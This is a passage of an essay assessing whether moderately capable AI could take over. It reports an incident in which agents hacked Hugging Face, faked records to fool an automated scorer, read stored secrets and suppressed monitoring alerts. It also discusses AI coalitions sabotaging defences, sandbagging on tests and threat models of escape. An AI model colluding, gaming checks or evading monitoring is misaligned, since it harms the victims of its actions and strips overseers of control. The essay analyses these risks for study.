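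The longer a plot takes, the more likely people are to discover it. Suppose they have a 5% chance of discovering it each month. A one-month plot then has a 95% chance of staying secret, but a five-year plot has only about a 5% chance. Some of the routes in earlier sections would take more than five years.

However, AIs could make many attempts. If they tried once a year, and each attempt had a 1% chance of ending in permanent takeover, the chance of a success within 50 years would be about 40%. But if people learned enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the total would never exceed 2%. So the strength of the objection depends on how well people can learn from failed attempts while the AIs are also improving. Some failures could also be terrible in themselves, as Sotala's threatened AI shows.

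### Would other AIs defend people?

If many companies and governments have AIs about as capable as the attacking AI, a small advantage over people doesn't give it an advantage over those AIs. A commenter on Mennen's essay thought an AI would need considerably superhuman abilities to defeat strategists with their own AI tools.

Karnofsky calls the balance of power a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. But in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* he argues that it doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against us. The rival AIs would then be on the attacker's side, and the outcome would depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

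This answer relies on an assumption about how other AIs would respond to a plot, which is the point most in doubt. A misaligned AI that learns of a plot can join it and hope for a share of the world, or report it and hope for a reward. Suppose a plotter needs the help of nine other AIs, and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is only 13%. But if all nine were trained in much the same way and always made the same choice, that chance would be 80%. A world with many AI companies is therefore much safer if their AIs differ enough to choose independently.

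The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives evidence for both sides. METR found that agents joined partly because they had a general inclination to help their "peers", which Karnofsky's answer depends on. But the victims also had help from an AI. According to a personal blog post, *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. Hugging Face complained that it couldn't use the leading commercial models because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker. OpenAI had switched off the equivalent filters for its own agents, so the defenders faced restrictions that the attackers didn't.

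The investigators also needed an AI, because they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and six days on site. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do much of the reading. METR reports that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. People may often be unable to check what AIs are doing without help from very similar AIs.

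*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence kills most or all of humanity. In response, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin examined its tools (biotechnology, hacking and persuasion) and concluded that the AI's success was "far from a slam dunk", largely because people could build technology to protect themselves. One reply, in the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, is that AIs would be supplying all this technology. If the best AIs had formed a coalition, they could avoid producing any defence that stood in their way.

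That reply doesn't require superintelligence, so it is a serious problem here too. But moderately capable AIs would find this sabotage harder to hide, since human experts could do some of the work themselves and check the rest. They might also wonder why an AI that was good at designing drugs was bad at designing vaccines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large group of experts, describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. So AIs can hold back on a test, but it would be much harder for them to hold back for years at several competing companies that each want the best product.

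### Would the world have prepared?

By the time an AI could mount a serious attack, people might have had human-level AI for several years. They would probably have used it to find security flaws in software, monitor other AIs, speed up medical research and study how to keep AIs under control. The attacker would have to overcome the defences this work produced, rather than today's.

*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, says people probably would not get those years, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky's Go and chess examples. If human-level AI quickly led to superintelligence, people would have little time to prepare, but a moderately capable AI would have just as little time to carry out a plot that took years.

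Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that humanity would use extra time well. On their book's website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* says that protecting the whole world against even the most foreseeable AI attacks would be the hardest thing humanity had ever done, and almost surely wouldn't work. They argue that weak AIs could patch superficial flaws in computer systems, but that an AI clever enough to fix the entire internet would almost surely be dangerous itself. A superintelligence would then find another way in that nobody had thought of.

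Most of this argument is much weaker when applied to a moderately capable AI. If the attacker is about as good at finding flaws as the AIs that people used to patch them, "superficial" patches will remove many of the flaws it could have found. The attacker would also be less likely to think of an attack that no person or other AI had considered.

However, the website's point that people are often slow to fix known problems applies to any attacker. Foreign spies can listen to US officials' calls because the American telephone network is easy to hack, and regulators have struggled to secure it. Rules that stop American laboratories from making dangerous DNA don't bind a laboratory abroad that will do it for a high enough price. People in a world full of human-level AI would know a great deal about its weaknesses, but they might still leave many of them unfixed.

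### Attack and defence in 2026

Computer security offers the best evidence so far on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that an attacker could use to run code on a website's server without logging in. OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

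If so, the defenders didn't stay ahead for long. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Website operators then spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it was installed. However, by 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

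AI can help find flaws faster, but people still have to install the fix on every machine. Suppose a flaw affects 50 million websites and 99% of them are fixed within a week. Half a million are still vulnerable, which is plenty for a criminal, or for an escaped AI that needs somewhere to run. Those sites are less useful to an AI trying to take control of a country. That AI has to get into particular power companies, armies and data centres, which are more likely to have installed the fix, and stay there unnoticed.

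Another kind of defence, formal verification, could eventually give defenders the advantage. Somebody writes a mathematical proof that a program can't go wrong in a specified way, and a computer checks every step. On 22 October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first. Writing these proofs used to be so laborious that verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system, took 20 person-years.

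A proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, however clever the attacker is, whereas a patch removes only one. Proofs also help when the AIs building the defences might side with the attacker. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a much simpler program can check it, but they do have to make sure that it proves the right thing.

But a proof covers only the properties somebody chose to state, and 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software. A proof also can't protect against careless people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began with login credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet, and a proof about the software wouldn't have stopped anyone from using them.

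Attackers will probably have the advantage for the next few years, because AI finds flaws faster than people patch all the affected systems. That advantage should shrink if people keep replacing old software with verified software. An AI only slightly better than people at hacking would therefore have reason to act before the old software is replaced.

### What did people do with the warnings?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover, but isn't sure they would let people stop it. He compares it to a civil war or revolution, where there are signs beforehand but people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. He also imagines scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble and the world goes on using them.

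The July 2026 attack shows how one company dealt with a series of warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents during training | None |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The people who lead the July response don't realise how serious this is |
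| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 4 July | Agents overload a shared server until it fails | OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the agents' messages, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | The agents set up a new message board | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intruder | OpenAI doesn't yet know that the intruder is its own |
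| 19 July | Another alert | OpenAI starts stopping the tests and makes the connection the next day |

OpenAI began shutting the activity down 68 days after the first note, although its staff had seen several signs in the meantime. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder before OpenAI had identified its own models as the cause, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into machine learning company Hugging Face*.

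The agents weren't trying hard to hide from people. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it studied contained faked records of what an agent had done, most of which were obvious small tests. When the agents explained why they wanted to alter the records, their aim was always to fool the automated scorer. An AI hiding from OpenAI's staff would presumably have given fewer warnings.

AIs can also interfere with the systems that monitor them. Axios reports that by the end of the episode, the agents had read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. California's attorney general cited this in a lawsuit the next month (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face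 hack*).

OpenAI took the episode seriously once it understood what had happened, calling it a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, isolated its test machines better and used more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning. It also briefly postponed the release of its next model, Astra. By November, it had released Astra and then an improved version.

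The authorities were slower to respond, with California suing OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack. According to Boone, the state argues that OpenAI misled the public and is a "public nuisance" because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major AI company has found the same problem and that the lawsuit appears to single it out.

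The lawsuit's most worrying allegation is that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents after its officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on this. If companies keep most failures to themselves, others can't learn from them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

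The US government had begun to oversee the release of models shortly before the July attack. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would let officials examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A Lawfare analysis called the result a licensing system in practice. So a government can take a model off the market quickly. But OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so a check before release wouldn't have caught it.

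People responded to this warning with better safeguards, a lawsuit and some short delays. Nobody stopped building more capable agents. Those responses might be enough against an AI with a small advantage, because every repair makes the next attempt harder. But OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon. Their developers would each have to make the same repairs.

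### What present systems lack

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current AI systems show early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control but can't yet cause one. It defines "loss of control" as AIs operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, AIs would need sufficient ability, a tendency to use it against people's control, and an environment that gave them the opportunity.

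At the time, agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, so they would have had trouble copying themselves to new machines. When they tried to evade oversight in laboratory tests, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. To escape human control, an AI would have to combine several such abilities over a long period in the real world.

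Some of this is out of date because the review came out in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents worked together for days and overcame quite a few unexpected obstacles. But OpenAI could still end the tests and lock the model away, so this was far from a permanent loss of control. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reached a similar conclusion with newer evidence. It found that AIs had some of the separate abilities needed to cause a full loss of control, but no evidence that current systems could cause one.

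The verdict in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also covers only AIs that actively undermine human control, not the case where people gradually hand over their decisions. It therefore has little bearing on the economic routes to disempowerment, which don't require an AI to escape. Some of the experts behind the report consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences would be so severe.

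### How likely is it?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the danger from how often comparable events have turned out badly. He calls these comparisons reference classes and treats them as a starting point that other arguments can adjust. The table gives his weighted averages for the first 50 years of superhuman AI.

| What he compares AI with | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources AI would control |
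| --- | --- | --- |
| A new species much more intelligent than the others | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | |
| Companies and governments | | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | |

He combines them in different ways and gets a chance of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He gets a chance of between 5% and 60% that AI will control the resources humans have now, with averages from about 16% to 26%. He thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe should lie between those of extinction and AI control.

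The gap between control and extinction fits the earlier sections, which described many ways for AIs to gain power and far fewer for them to kill everyone. But the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The control figure is mostly a share of resources, so 20% could mean that AIs have a one in five chance of taking over the whole world, or that they will certainly control a fifth of it.

The extinction figures also depend heavily on choices that nobody can test. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. This gives an estimate of 50% if we count humans as the only intelligent species, 6% if we count them as one of eight great apes, and 0.1% if we count them as one of 450 primates. The comparison with inventions has a similar problem, since no invention has yet wiped out humanity. Under Freitas-Groff's starting assumption, the estimated chance that the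 next dangerous invention will do so is 0.5/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of dangerous inventions so far. The chance is about 6% if we count seven such inventions and 0.6% if we count 81.

He describes the exercise as rough, and its biggest limitation for our question is that it concerns superhuman AI. The comparison with companies and governments probably suits moderately capable AI best, because a large team of human-level AIs is more like an organisation than a new species. Organisations are far more powerful than individuals and control much of the world's wealth, but so far people still run them.

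Experts' own guesses about the chance of an AI catastrophe vary even more. Axios lists estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton estimates 10 to 20%, but he also said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

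None of these figures separates moderately capable AI from superintelligence. Two experts could both put the total risk at 20%, even if one attributes 1 percentage point of it to AI weaker than superintelligence and the other attributes 10.

Even an expert who gave a separate figure for moderately capable AI would have to say how long that stage will last. If such AI had a 0.5% chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1% over two years and 22% over 50. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could therefore give a very low figure for moderately capable AI even if they think it is quite dangerous.
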